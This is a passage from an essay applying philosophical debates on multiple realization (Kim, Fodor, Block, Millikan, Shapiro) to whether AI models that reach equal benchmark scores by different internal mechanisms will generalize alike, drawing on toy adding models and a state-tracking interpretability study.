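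Loewer argues that Fodor was committed to the metaphysical version and that it is immensely implausible. It would be no more plausible for AI models, whose computations determine their outputs. But an evaluator needs only the light version. Comparing many models can give an evaluator good evidence of a pattern in their outputs without examining any mechanism.

### Realizers that overlap

Fodor did not explain what heterogeneous realizers might have in common. Lenny Clapp and Sydney Shoemaker proposed an answer in 2001, and Jessica Wilson had defended a similar one in 1999. Their idea is that realizers which differ overall may still share some of their *causal powers*, the things that an object can do or undergo because it has a certain property. Towl, in *The Subset View of Realization*, gives the definition. A physical property P realizes a mental property M when the powers that come with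 M are a subset of those that come with P:

S(M) ⊆ S(P), where S(M) is not empty.

Suppose P1 comes with the powers A, B, C, D, E and F, and P2 with E, F, G and H. If M consists of the powers E and F, anything with P1 or P2 has M. M differs from both P1 and P2 because it comes with fewer powers than either. It also differs from the disjunction of P1 and P2, because a third property that came with E and F would realize it too.

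Towl's example is the firing of C-fibres, the nerve fibre activity that philosophers traditionally use as the human realizer of pain. C-fibre firing causes wincing and avoidance. It can also send a current to an electrode or make a cell take up a biological tracer. Only wincing and avoidance belong to pain, and a very different state in another animal could cause both without the other effects.

This would answer Kim's argument from causal powers. Kim held that each instance of pain has the causal powers of its realizer, and that pains with different realizers therefore belong to different kinds. But in a 1993 version of the principle, which Towl quotes, Kim allowed in brackets that a mental instance might have only a subset of its realizer's powers. If so, two pains can have different realizers and still have the same powers *as pains*.

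The two adding models use different mechanisms but share an effect that the label doesn't require. Both output correct sums of numbers with up to six digits. Both must also register, for every column, whether a carry arrives from the right, which the definition of six-digit addition doesn't mention. The carrying model does this by passing the carries along, and the look-ahead model by searching for them. A researcher who knew where to look could read this information from the internals of either model.

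### Objections to the overlap reply

Towl collects five objections to the subset view, three of which concern what sort of thing M is. One of these three is that a person in pain seems to have two powers to wince, one from the pain and one from the C-fibres. Towl replies that the person has only one such power, in virtue of both properties. M is still useful to scientists because it captures what differently built systems have in common.

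John Heil asks why M isn't then another physical property. Towl considers replying that it is, and that neuroscience has no term for it. A related worry is that M adds nothing to the world. Painting something scarlet is enough to make it red, and having one's C-fibres fire likewise seems to be enough to be in pain. Towl admits to having no full solution but answers that the objection would also count against mass, which accounts for only some of the causal powers of any object that has it.

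An evaluator can leave these three questions open, because predictions depend on which powers occur together, whatever M is. The remaining two objections are more serious. Table salt and sugar share a causal power, since both dissolve in water, but they dissolve differently. Water molecules pull salt's sodium and chlorine ions apart, whereas sugar molecules separate from one another and stay whole. Chemists have no kind called "salt-sugar", because findings about one may not hold for the other. For example, salt water conducts electricity well because it contains free ions, and it would be wrong to infer that sugar water does too. Towl calls such groups *spurious kinds*. A holly leaf and a green glass bottle form another, since the leaf looks green because it reflects green light and the bottle because it lets green light through.

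The subset view also allows too many properties. If the powers A, B and C together make up a property, it is unclear why A and B alone should not. A coffee cup can leave a round impression in clay and look ivory-coloured, but no single property of the cup explains both powers. Something other than the powers themselves has to distinguish the sets that make up a property from those that do not.

The objection about projectibility has the same source. Towl first gives the natural defence of the subset view. On this defence, C-fibres and another realizer of pain need not resemble each other physically, because they share the powers that belong to pain, and perhaps that is similarity enough. But two objects can have the same power because of quite different properties, as salt and sugar do, so finding the power in both is no reason to expect them to share anything more.

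Towl suggests counting a set of powers as a real property only if the powers tend to occur together, so that finding some of them is good evidence of the others. For example, something that looks spherical will probably roll down a slope and leave a round impression in clay. This requirement deals with the salt-sugar and coffee cup cases, but it weakens the overlap reply as an answer to Kim. The shared property was supposed to explain why one may project from one realizer to another. On Towl's proposal, investigators must find out which powers can be projected before they can tell which property the realizers share.

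### The dormitive virtue problem

In a play by Molière, a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which is just a power to put people to sleep. Block believes that Kim sees the resemblance among realizers of pain in much the same way, with all of them causing what pain causes, as sleeping drugs all cause sleep. This similarity is real, but it is a poor guide to anything else about the drugs. For example, naloxone can reverse an overdose of opium but not one of barbiturates.

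The statement "models with six-digit addition get six-digit sums right" is true by definition. A model that got one wrong would not count as having six-digit addition, so no test result could refute or confirm the statement.

Whether a particular model deserves the label remains uncertain, because a test of 10,000 sums covers only one in a hundred million of the possible ones. An evaluator could remove this uncertainty by redefining six-digit addition as a score of at least 99% on the test, but the label would then no longer imply anything about other sums, and predicting the model's performance on those would become the uncertain step.

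Effects that a definition guarantees can still be worth knowing. Block recounts Putnam's explanation of why a round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole with a diagonal of one inch. Given that the peg and the board are solid and rigid, geometry is enough to explain this, whether they are made of metal, wood or glass. Similarly, a program could use any model with six-digit addition to subtract. To find 700 − 258, it would have the model compute 258 + c for one value of c after another until the answer was 700. This works whatever mechanism the model uses to add. Kim has no reason to deny it, because it follows from the definition and facts about the program, without projecting from one mechanism to another.

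Projectibility becomes an issue only for effects outside the definition. For these, the overlap reply depends heavily on which realizers are in the group. Suppose that the carrying procedure works for numbers of any length, and add the model that looks up its answers in a table:

| | Carrying model | Look-ahead model | Table model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers with up to six digits | Right | Right | Right | Guaranteed by the label |
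| Registers whether a carry reaches each column | Yes | Yes | No | Shared by two mechanisms |
| 9,999,999 + 1 | Right | Wrong | No entry | Open |

The table model doesn't need to register carries, so once it joins the group, the three models are sure to share only what the label guarantees. The same is true of any functional property, because functionalists count anything that plays the role as a realizer. The powers common to *all possible* realizers can't include more than the role ensures. Clapp and Shoemaker's idea therefore supports informative projections only within a narrower group whose members share some further power, and someone has to find out which mechanisms belong to it. This resembles Kim's separate psychologies for humans and Martians, although one group may contain several mechanisms.

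The bottom row of the table also depends on which sums an evaluator cares about. For 9,999,999 + 1, the look-ahead model would have to inspect seven columns to detect the carry into the leading digit. It inspects six, finds only nines, and omits the leading 1, so its answer is all zeros. This kind of failure requires a carry to pass through six columns in a row, which happens in about one in two million sums of random seven-digit numbers. A projection from carrying models to look-ahead models would therefore be almost perfectly reliable for random seven-digit sums but would fail for sums chosen to produce long carries.

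A defender of the label might redefine it as the ability to add numbers of any length. The look-ahead model would then no longer count as having the capability. The generalization would be true again, but only because any model that still counted would succeed at 9,999,999 + 1 by definition.

Animal pain is a real example of this choice. Bermúdez and Cahen, citing Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, report that octopuses have receptors for mechanical damage, as humans do, but lack the receptors that make extreme cold painful to humans. If being caused by extreme cold is part of the pain role, octopuses don't have pain in this sense, and the generalization "extreme cold causes pain" is true by definition. If it isn't part of the role, octopuses can have pain, but the generalization is false of them. Neither definition gives an informative law about cold and pain that covers both species.

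Gresham's law suggests that functional properties can sometimes support predictions that go beyond their definitions. Roughly, something is money because people accept it in exchange for goods, and hoarding is not part of that definition. If people have hoarded the more valuable currency whether it was made of gold, silver or shells, then knowing that something is money helps us predict when people will hoard it. The explanation presumably lies with the people who use money, since the materials have so little in common.

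Towl takes a similar example from the philosopher Gene Witmer, the generalization that things written after brainstorming are better than things written without it. Term papers and advertisements can both support this generalization because the same process produced them, even if they share no relevant internal property. AI models with different mechanisms might likewise have more in common than their label because developers trained them in similar ways.

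## Why different mechanisms might still behave alike

Fodor could not say why money made of gold, paper or shells should obey a single law. Loewer takes up the question and discusses an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot found in London's birth records that boys had outnumbered girls in each of the previous 82 years. In principle, someone could explain this by tracing the physics and chemistry of each conception and adding up the results, but the outcome would still look like an enormous coincidence. Kitcher prefers the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation, which appeals to natural selection.

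Loewer thinks Kitcher is partly right, but denies that an extra law of biology or economics, over and above physics, would help. He compares two worlds with exactly the same physical facts and laws, where Gresham's law is an additional law of nature in only one. In both worlds, people hoard gold on the same occasions, and economists make the same predictions with the same success. So the additional law can't be what makes different kinds of money behave alike. Loewer concludes that the explanation, if there is one, must lie within physics.

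Saying that A-models and B-models are both "good at reasoning" doesn't explain why both succeed on a new task. The explanation has to come from what the task demands or from how developers produced the models. An evaluator who knew that explanation would also have the grounds for linking the two mechanisms that the worked example with HA and HB required.

### Limits on what can do the job

Block's "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but no real teacup has enough structure to do either. The limits may be loose for a simple device. An "and" gate, which gives an output only when both of its inputs are on, could be made of cats, mice and cheese. Far fewer structures could think. Block guesses that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could, and that every thinker may have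 to work either by explicit rules, like a digital computer, or by a large network of adjustable connections.

These guesses could be wrong, but Block would find it amazing if there were no limits on how a property can be realized. Any limit makes the property's realizers alike in some respect, because they all have to satisfy it, and this counts against Kim's assumption that they are thoroughly heterogeneous. Block thinks that finding green jadeite gives us a slight reason to expect green nephrite. There are presumably a limited number of ways to make a stone that looks like jade, and one real resemblance between two things makes another a little more likely.

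A limit on size rules out one of the three models with six-digit addition. There are a trillion pairs of numbers with up to six digits, and the table model needs an entry for each, which a network with ten billion internal numbers can't hold. Among networks of that size, only the carrying and look-ahead models remain, and both register whether a carry reaches each column. The limit therefore restores a shared property that the label alone couldn't guarantee. It doesn't distinguish between the two remaining models, though, and they give different answers to 9,999,999 + 1.

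The one-layer bracket networks may be a real case. None of them learned the nesting rule, perhaps because a single layer has too little structure for it, at least under the training that Li and colleagues used.

Block admits that we don't know how strict the limits on minds are, so we don't know how wrong Kim's picture of science is. Limits on AI models are easier to study, because researchers can train many small networks that differ in only one way.

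### Selection for an effect

David Papineau thinks multiple realization would be incredible without some special explanation. Bodily damage causes one internal state in octopuses and another in humans, and both states make the animal withdraw. If the two states have nothing physical in common, we need to explain why they have the same effect. Papineau compares this to finding that everyone on a diet of reheated Brussels sprouts got inflamed knees, through a virus in one person, gout in another and a missing nutrient in a third. Two such cases might be a coincidence, but nobody would believe that a long list was.

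Papineau argues that different mechanisms behave alike because selection preserved each one for having the same effect. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, reports that Graham Macdonald proposed the same solution, and that it covers trial-and-error learning as well as natural selection. In engineering, for example, water heaters contain thermostats of many designs, and all of them switch off the heating when the water is hot enough because designers chose them to do that. Papineau thinks selection is the only explanation of this kind. In a science such as meteorology, where nothing selects for effects, he expects the cases that obey a law to share some physical property that explains why they do.

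Training an AI model resembles natural selection. Developers typically start with a network whose internal numbers are random, measure its errors on a set of examples, and repeatedly adjust the numbers to reduce the errors. Biological mutations aren't directed this way, but in both processes any mechanism that produces the right effect can succeed. This helps explain why the bracket models scored alike while following different rules. Millikan finds the same thing in human learning, where people multiply in their heads by different methods depending on which facts they remember easily.

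Godman (2014) argues in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* that selection for an effect gives us reason to expect that effect from every realizer, but little reason to expect them to share anything else. Godman cites Mark Couch's observation that after biologists group eyes together as organs that respond to light, they find few other generalizations that hold for all eyes. According to Godman, Papineau accepts that selection may support single laws rather than the many laws we expect of a natural kind, but does not consider this a decisive problem.

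Millikan doubts that the thermostat example involves a law. The heater in Millikan's childhood home was a tank over a coal furnace, and campers heat water by leaving a black plastic container in the sun. Neither has a thermostat. If we refuse to call them water heaters for that reason, "all water heaters have thermostats" is true by definition.

Block distinguishes properties produced by selection, learning or design, within nature's limits, from properties produced by the peculiarities of a realizer. During the Second World War, American pilots' sinuses expanded at altitude in unpressurized aircraft and set off pains from old dental work done without local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because neighbouring areas of the brain receive signals from the cheek and the hand. Evolution is very unlikely to have favoured these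 reactions, so we have little reason to expect them in Martians with different brains.

Block contrasts these cases with a finding by the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will tend to choose others that resemble it. Shepard found that the probability of extending a response from one stimulus to another falls off roughly exponentially with the distance *d* between them in an abstract psychological space:

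probability ∝ e^(−kd)

Here *k* is a constant, so each additional unit of distance reduces the probability by the same proportion. The pattern holds for pigeons perceiving colours and for people perceiving Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build this pattern into the creature. Block would expect the same pattern in the next evolved species, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

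Block concludes that being a kind is relative and comes in degrees. Perceptual systems with different realizers form a good kind for predicting Shepard's curve, but a much poorer one for predicting where someone will feel a missing hand. If Block is right, Kim and Fodor were both wrong to look for a single answer to whether a multiply realized property is a kind.

So if training selected for a behaviour, we have good reason to expect it from every AI model that completed the training successfully, whatever its mechanism. We have less reason to expect the models to agree on *by-products*, meaning behaviour that made no difference to their errors in training. In the bracket experiment, for example, the counting rule and the nesting rule gave the same answer on every training string, so a model's answer to "())(" was a by-product, and the models disagreed on it.

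By-products can still be projectible when there are few ways of doing a task. Block points out that selection works within nature's limits, which matter more for complex functions than for simple ones. An eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing too much information, and only some materials are transparent enough for this. If every feasible eye has some further feature as a result, we can project that feature from one species to another, even though evolution never selected for it.

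It can also be hard to tell by-products from selected effects, because stories about selection are easy to invent. One such story is that evolution made pain distracting so that animals would attend to its cause, but Block notes that someone with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear would do better to ignore the ankle. Evaluators of AI models have an advantage here, because somebody can check whether the training examples include the cases of interest. Outsiders often can't, since developers seldom publish the training data of commercial models.

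### Shared ancestry

Millikan thinks that many sciences rely on a different source of similarity, which is shared history. Cats resemble each other because they descend from other cats, whereas pure samples of diethyl ether all boil at the same temperature because of what ether is. Millikan calls a group like cats a *historical kind*. Its members are alike because they are copies of one another or of the same models, or because the same historical environment shaped them. Usually both are true.

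One of Millikan's examples is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. The manufacturer built every Valiant from the same plans, with the same materials and machines, so anyone who knew a few of them could predict how others would wear. The fenders of one left outdoors would rust out before the rest of the body, and its ball joints would need replacing long before the engine began to burn oil. Presumably nobody designed the fenders to rust first, so copying can support predictions about by-products, which selection alone rarely does.

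Millikan concludes that human psychology and robot psychology are different sciences, assuming the robot's designers did not copy its principles from humans. The same functional definitions might apply to both, but that wouldn't justify drawing conclusions about one from studying the other. Biologists have applied mathematical models of economic bargaining to the evolution of animal behaviour, but they can't learn about animals by observing markets. Similar selection pressures don't provide much justification either. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with remarkably similar motions, using quite different bones and muscles, but frogs swim differently.

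The closest thing in AI to the Valiant is a group of models adapted from the same *base model*, a large model that developers train once and then modify for various uses. Because the adapted models start with identical internal numbers, they should share the base model's by-products until further training changes them.

Developers can also copy a model's behaviour by *distillation*, which means training a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student may have a different internal design, so distillation doesn't necessarily copy the teacher's mechanism. Godman's work on culture helps explain what this kind of copying can preserve.

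Godman argues that inherited similarity in biology usually depends on a stable underlying mechanism. Limbed animals originally formed separate digits when the tissue between them died, but newts and salamanders form them by growing parts of the limb at different rates. The digits of salamanders and ducks still have a common ancestor, but they lack many of the features they might have shared if the mechanism had not changed.

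Culture can preserve information as it passes from one medium to another. Healers in northeastern Brazil diagnose a condition called *peito aberto*, or "open chest", by measuring a string twice against the patient's forearm and then checking whether it closes around the chest. People pass this knowledge on through stories, gestures, demonstrations and tools. An anthropologist who learns about the diagnosis from a story can predict what a healer will do, because the story preserves the procedure.

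The rule a student model learns should likewise depend on what the teacher's outputs contain. Suppose the teacher is a counting model and the student sees only which strings of the original kind the teacher accepts. A nesting model would have given the same answers, so the student could learn either rule. If the developers add misordered strings, the teacher's answers will differ from a nesting model's, and the student will probably learn the counting rule.

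Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they don't quite fit Millikan's assumption about robots. This gives us some reason to project from people to language models when the relevant pattern appears in text, but much less when the pattern depends on the wiring of the human brain and doesn't appear in what people write.

Historical kinds have exceptions because copying is imperfect and environments change. Some Manx cats, for example, have no tails. Godman adds that members of a larger family usually have less in common. All Buddhist traditions share a few commitments and practices, but a scholar can generalize much more from one Soto Zen community to another than across Buddhism as a whole. Similarly, we should expect to generalize more among models adapted from one base model than among all models trained on internet text.

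### When the details drop out

Physics provides examples of similar behaviour that involve neither selection nor shared ancestry. Batterman (2017), in *Autonomy of Theories*, points out that theories which treat fluids as continuous predict their behaviour extremely well, even though fluids consist of molecules. More generally, systems that differ radically at small scales can behave almost identically at larger ones. Physicists typically explain this by arguing that the small-scale differences are irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

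Sums of random numbers are a simple illustration. Suppose we toss a fair coin 100 times and add up the results, counting heads as +1 and tails as −1. We also add up 100 numbers drawn at random between −√3 and √3, with every value equally likely. In both procedures, a single draw has an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, but the procedures are otherwise quite different.

By the central limit theorem, both totals approximately follow the same bell curve, and each exceeds 20 about 2% of the time. Little besides the average and variance of the individual draws affects this, but other details of the draws do affect the most extreme results. The coins can never total more than 100, whereas the other procedure can total up to 173.

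Physicists use a more elaborate argument of this type, called *renormalization*, to explain why different materials behave alike near certain changes of state. They describe a material at coarser and coarser scales and work out which small-scale differences fade and which persist. If all the differences between two materials fade, the materials behave the same way at large scales. Physicists call this *universality*.

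This may look like a counterexample to Papineau's claim that only selection can explain why realizers with nothing relevant in common share effects. Papineau could reply that the two random procedures do have something relevant in common, their average and variance. The dispute matters little to an evaluator, because either explanation would justify predicting one mechanism's behavior from another's.

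Woodward (2023), in *Batter (man)ing Fundamentalism*, defines irrelevance in a way that also applies outside physics. Suppose an outcome depends on both upper-level and lower-level facts. The lower-level facts are irrelevant to the outcome, given the upper-level facts, if no change to them that leaves the upper-level facts the same would affect the outcome. For example, given a fluid's pressure, density and velocity, further facts about its molecules affect much of its large-scale behaviour only through a few quantities such as viscosity.

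Woodward emphasizes that the irrelevance of underlying details is a matter of degree and depends on the outcome being explained. Classical theory explains many properties of dilute gases without quantum mechanics, but it fails for specific heats (the heat needed to warm a gas by one degree).

In the bracket experiment, a model can score 99% by following either a counting rule or a nesting rule. For new strings of the original kind, changing the rule while keeping the score fixed makes practically no difference to the model's answer, so the rule is irrelevant given the score. But for "())(", changing the rule from counting to nesting changes the answer from "accept" to "reject". An evaluator can safely ignore the mechanism only when it is irrelevant in this sense to the target cases.

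Physicists can often calculate which details are irrelevant to how a system behaves. Woodward warns that it would be naive to expect explanations that work for fluids to transfer directly to brains, genetics or economies, and the same caution applies to AI models. Without a comparable theory of trained networks, an evaluator has to compare models that get the same score by different mechanisms and find out where their answers differ.

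### Do separately trained models converge?

If similar training and limits on what can work constrain models strongly enough, separately trained models should resemble each other internally as well as in their answers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that networks' *representations*, the patterns of numbers into which they convert their inputs, become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if some train on images and others on text. One argument for this, close to Block's point about complex functions, is that each further task a network has to perform rules out some representations that would have been good enough for its other tasks.

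Small networks provide evidence both for convergence and for its limits. The Clock and Pizza networks both learned to place numbers on circles, although they were trained only to give correct sums. We would expect this if the task leaves few good ways to represent the numbers. The bracket networks did not converge on a single rule, perhaps because their training left open how to treat misordered strings, whereas modular addition has one correct answer for every sum.

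Networks can also use similar representations differently. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but three circles from a Clock network and a Pizza network, only the Pizza network became less accurate. Similar representations are therefore weak evidence that two models will respond alike when someone removes a component.

Which items two models place close together may be better evidence about how they will generalize. If Shepard's curve applies to AI models, models that place the same items close together should tend to extend what they learn about one item to the same neighbours.

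## Whether equally capable models use different mechanisms

Kim could assume that realizers differ because his opponents insisted that they do. Lawrence Shapiro's point about steel and aluminium corkscrews is half of a dilemma he posed in 2000. If two realizers do their job in the same way, as those corkscrews do, they are not a case of multiple realization. But if they do it in different ways, as a winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew do, they are different kinds of thing, and we should expect few if any laws to cover both, apart from the trivial one that corkscrews remove corks.

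Weiskopf (2020), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, calls this Shapiro's dilemma and notes how close it is to Kim's argument. Neither outcome suits philosophers who want psychology to have its own laws. The first would suit an evaluator of AI models, though, because if equally capable models share a mechanism, results from one are good evidence about the others.

Shapiro's main biological example was the eye. Insects have compound eyes, which work differently from the camera eyes of vertebrates. He thought all we can say about eyes in general is that they are for seeing, which is true by definition. He still considered the category useful, because comparing the two types helps biologists work out which features of a camera eye matter to seeing.

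### Rosenberg and Weiskopf on the dilemma

Papineau uses natural selection to explain why different mechanisms have the same effect. Rosenberg (2001) uses it in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* to argue that the mechanisms will usually be different. Selection favours structures for their effects, so it doesn't favour either of two structures whose effects are the same. Rosenberg admits that this doesn't guarantee different mechanisms, but thinks it makes them overwhelmingly probable over time. Each new adaptation also changes the conditions that competitors face, so no single way of doing a job stays the best forever.

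One of Rosenberg's examples is the generalization that all genes are made of DNA. Biologists had to change it to "DNA or RNA" when they discovered retroviruses. Prions, which are proteins that pass their shape on to other proteins, then showed that not everything with a hereditary function is a nucleic acid.

Rosenberg also rejects Shapiro's suggestion that "eye" is still useful for collecting things for biologists to study. Rosenberg argues that a category that does only this explains nothing, and defenders of the special sciences wanted categories that explain. Rosenberg cites Kitcher's account of why parents pass on genes on different chromosomes independently. Chromosomes come in pairs, the members of each pair exchange segments, and one member of each pair goes on to the next stage. Any process of this form has the same result, whatever the chromosomes are made of. Rosenberg concludes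 that anyone who relies on such explanations, without laws about the functional kinds themselves, must explain how they work.

Shapiro's consolation doesn't help an evaluator either. A label such as "state tracking" might be a convenient heading for a research programme, but if people use a score to make forecasts, the label also needs to support prediction.

Rosenberg's argument applies only partly to AI training. Training selects mechanisms by their effects, but models can end up with different mechanisms only if training can produce at least two that work well enough. Rosenberg states the same condition for evolution. Researchers have to examine trained models to find out whether this condition holds for a given task.

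Weiskopf accepts that realizers often differ in ways that matter to their function, but argues that they can still share informative generalizations. His example is Mach bands, an illusion in which an observer looking at a gradual shift from dark to light sees an extra-dark stripe at one end and an extra-bright stripe at the other. Primates, cats and horseshoe crabs all experience it, even though horseshoe crabs have compound eyes.

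The standard explanation is that the illusion, known as Mach bands, is a side effect of *lateral inhibition*, which sharpens edges by having strongly stimulated cells weaken the signals of their neighbours. In the horseshoe crab, a nearly random tangle of fibres produces this inhibition using the chemical histamine. Mammals have layered retinas with many more types of cell, and their inhibiting cells use a different chemical. Weiskopf mentions doubts about whether lateral inhibition causes Mach bands, but horseshoe crabs and mammals share the illusion whatever its cause, and the fact that eyes are for seeing doesn't imply that they would.

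Shapiro had also discussed lateral inhibition, and took it as a sign that there are few ways to build a visual system. Weiskopf replies that the constraint is on what the parts do, not on what they are. Despite this disagreement, both philosophers would predict that a newly discovered animal with good eyesight has lateral inhibition. Neither should expect a drug that blocks it in a cat to block it in a horseshoe crab, and such a drug would do nothing in the silicon retinas that engineers have built.

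In Weiskopf's other main example, many different mechanisms produce the same effect. Researchers simulated a circuit of three nerve cells that controls part of a lobster's digestion, varying the number, type and strength of the connections. More than 450,000 versions produced the right rhythm. A physiologist who knows that an animal has this kind of rhythm generator can explain some of its behaviour without knowing which version it has.

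### Do language models change the case?

Thomas Polger and Shapiro think that philosophers have accepted multiple realization too easily. On the Blog of the APA, they set out four conditions that two things must meet to count as different realizations of a kind:

- One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another system puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second system are among those that qualify them for the kind in the first.
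- They differ by more than the ordinary variation among members of that kind.

An experiment with ferrets shows how hard it can be to meet all four. Researchers redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and the animals could still see. According to Polger (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, sceptics reply that the rewired ferrets saw much less well than normal ones, and that the rewired tissue had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. It is therefore doubtful that the rewired and normal ferrets had the same capacity, and also doubtful that they saw by different means.

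*Aliens, Octopuses, and Robots, Again* extends this sceptical line of argument to language models. It points out that theorists of the 1960s and 1970s expected machines to use language well, and therefore asked for more than impressive conversation. Most agreed that a system has psychological states only if it fits a whole psychological theory, and the paper argues that language models do not yet fit one.

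McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful and regard deep neural networks as the most plausible artificial realizations so far of human capacities such as recognizing speech and processing language. They grant that nobody has conclusively shown that any particular network realizes such a capacity, and that doing so would take more detailed technical and philosophical work.

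McGrath and Russin's main argument is that even if psychological states have many possible realizers, it doesn't follow that psychologists can ignore the brain. They compare psychologists to someone trying to learn the rules of chess by watching people play. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move the same way. This clue is useful even though people can also play chess with other objects, such as coconuts.

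This dispute is mostly about whether a person and a machine can share a psychological state. Comparing two models on one task doesn't require settling it, because "puts three objects in the right order" can apply to both models whether or not either has a mind. The chess example is still relevant to that comparison, because a model's mechanism can be a good clue to what it will do next, even though a capability label doesn't specify the mechanism.

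### Two ways to follow a series of swaps

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that language models can do the same task by different mechanisms. It studies *state tracking*, which means keeping account of a situation as it changes. The models had to follow the order of three or five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Many other tracking problems, such as evaluating a long logical expression, can be reduced mathematically to the five-object version of this task.

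Suppose that three cups stand in the order ABC. Someone swaps the first two cups, then the last two, then the first two again, and then the last two again. Working through the swaps one at a time gives:

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB

An *associative algorithm* doesn't work through them one at a time. It combines neighbouring swaps into larger moves, which is legitimate because the grouping makes no difference as long as the order stays the same:

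a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Swapping the first two cups and then the last two moves the first cup to the end. The third and fourth swaps do the same. Moving the first cup to the end twice turns ABC into BCA and then into CAB, which is the right answer. Each round of combining doubles the number of swaps a single move covers, so four swaps take two rounds and a hundred take only seven.

A *parity-associative algorithm* first takes a shortcut by checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd. An even number of swaps from ABC can produce only three of the six possible orders (ABC, BCA and CAB), so knowing that there are four swaps eliminates the other three. The algorithm then combines moves in groups to work out the remaining information, such as the position of C. If C is in first place, the answer must be CAB, the only even order that begins with C.

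The experiment also included moves that take more than one swap, but each of these is odd or even as well, so the shortcut still works.

Li, Guo and Andreas generated a million different sequences of 100 rearrangements for each number of objects. They used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. In most experiments, they started with a 160-million-parameter model pretrained on ordinary text, from the Pythia family of open research models. They then trained it to give the objects' current order after every rearrangement.

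They then examined the trained models with two methods. For *activation patching*, they chose two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran a model on the second sequence but replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from the first. If this moved the answer towards the correct one for the first sequence, the replaced part must have contributed to the answer. They also trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to recover facts from the model's internal state, such as whether the current order is odd or even. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

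The researchers had worked out beforehand what both methods should find for four possible algorithms. They found no sign of two of these, step-by-step simulation and a fully parallel calculation. Instead, the models fell into two groups, and the two methods always agreed on which group a model belonged to:

| | Associative models | Parity-associative models |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, according to probes | Recoverable at the final layer or not at all | Recoverable from early layers |
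| Effect of patching in the middle layers | Restores odd-or-even and the rest of the answer together | Can restore part of the answer but leave odd-or-even wrong |
| Early components that attend mostly to odd moves | None found | Several |
| Course of training | Both parts of the answer improve together | Odd-or-even comes first, the exact order later |
| Longer sequences | Both parts fail at the same length | The exact order fails at a shorter length than odd-or-even |

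The last row matters most to someone using a score for prediction. Both types of model were almost perfect on sequences up to some length, usually close to the length of their training sequences, and much less accurate on longer ones. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the other type did.

In a small additional experiment, Li, Guo and Andreas trained five GPT-2 models on sequences of 10 rearrangements, then 25, then 50 and finally 100. After training on length 25, all five models were perfect at that length. The two that had learned the associative algorithm generalized to length 50, but the three that had learned the other algorithm did not. An evaluator with only the scores at length 25 could not have told the two groups apart.

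Five models is a small sample. Also, in their experiments on the causes of the difference, Li, Guo and Andreas classified models by how their accuracy changed with length instead of examining their internals each time, so those results can't provide independent evidence that the mechanism explains the difference in accuracy. Whatever the explanation, evaluators still face the problem that models with equal scores at one length had unequal scores at another.

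In both types, accuracy also drops sharply beyond a certain sequence length instead of declining gradually, a similarity Weiskopf might have predicted. Nobody trained the models to fail in this way, and the label "state tracking" doesn't imply it. This may be because both algorithms combine moves in groups, or because all the models were trained on sequences of the same length. In either case, someone who had studied only associative models could have predicted that the others would show a sharp drop too, but not the length at which it would occur.

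The two algorithms seem to count as different realizations by Polger and Shapiro's standard. The models solve the same task but differ in a step that helps produce their answers, and the difference is more than one model being slightly better than the other. Someone could still describe both mechanisms as "combining moves in groups" and count them as one, much as "pulls the cork by leverage" covers two types of corkscrew. This broader description is enough to predict that a model will handle 20 rearrangements after training on 100, but not whether a model that has mastered 25 will manage 50.

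### What determines the algorithm

Very little may separate a model that learns one algorithm from a model that learns the other. In some of the experiments, the only difference was the order in which the training examples arrived. The size of the model had little effect. The design of the network and its earlier training had more:

| Starting point | Algorithm learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, with or without earlier training on text | Roughly half of the models learned each |
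| Pythia, with earlier training on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, without earlier training | Mostly parity-associative |

Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a model learned. They first trained some models to predict only whether the final order was odd or even, then trained them on the full task, and these models learned the parity-associative algorithm. This also worked on Pythia models already trained on text, which would otherwise have tended to learn the associative algorithm.

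Another preliminary task had the opposite effect. New models first learned to predict the next word in generated documents whose "words" were rearrangements. Some of these words tended to occur together, as words about one topic do in ordinary text. Models trained on this task always went on to learn the associative algorithm. When the words were completely random, the preliminary training made no difference.

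These results make it hard to treat Pythia models that track state as a single type, even when they have the same size and final task. An evaluator would also want to know what a model learned before the final task. Developers often train commercial models in many stages, and outsiders may know little about the earlier ones.

The study's models, however, are tiny by current standards and did only one kind of task. The patterns the researchers looked for are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, so a model that works in some other way could show them too. Li, Guo and Andreas expect the real mechanisms to be more complicated than the two algorithms they describe. They also leave open whether language models use anything similar to follow events in a story.

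### More than one mechanism in a single model

Kim thought that one species, or at worst one person, would be uniform enough for a local psychology. The corresponding hope for AI is that each model at least does a given task in one way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) cast doubt on this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of connected components that can reproduce a model's behaviour on a task when researchers disable everything else.

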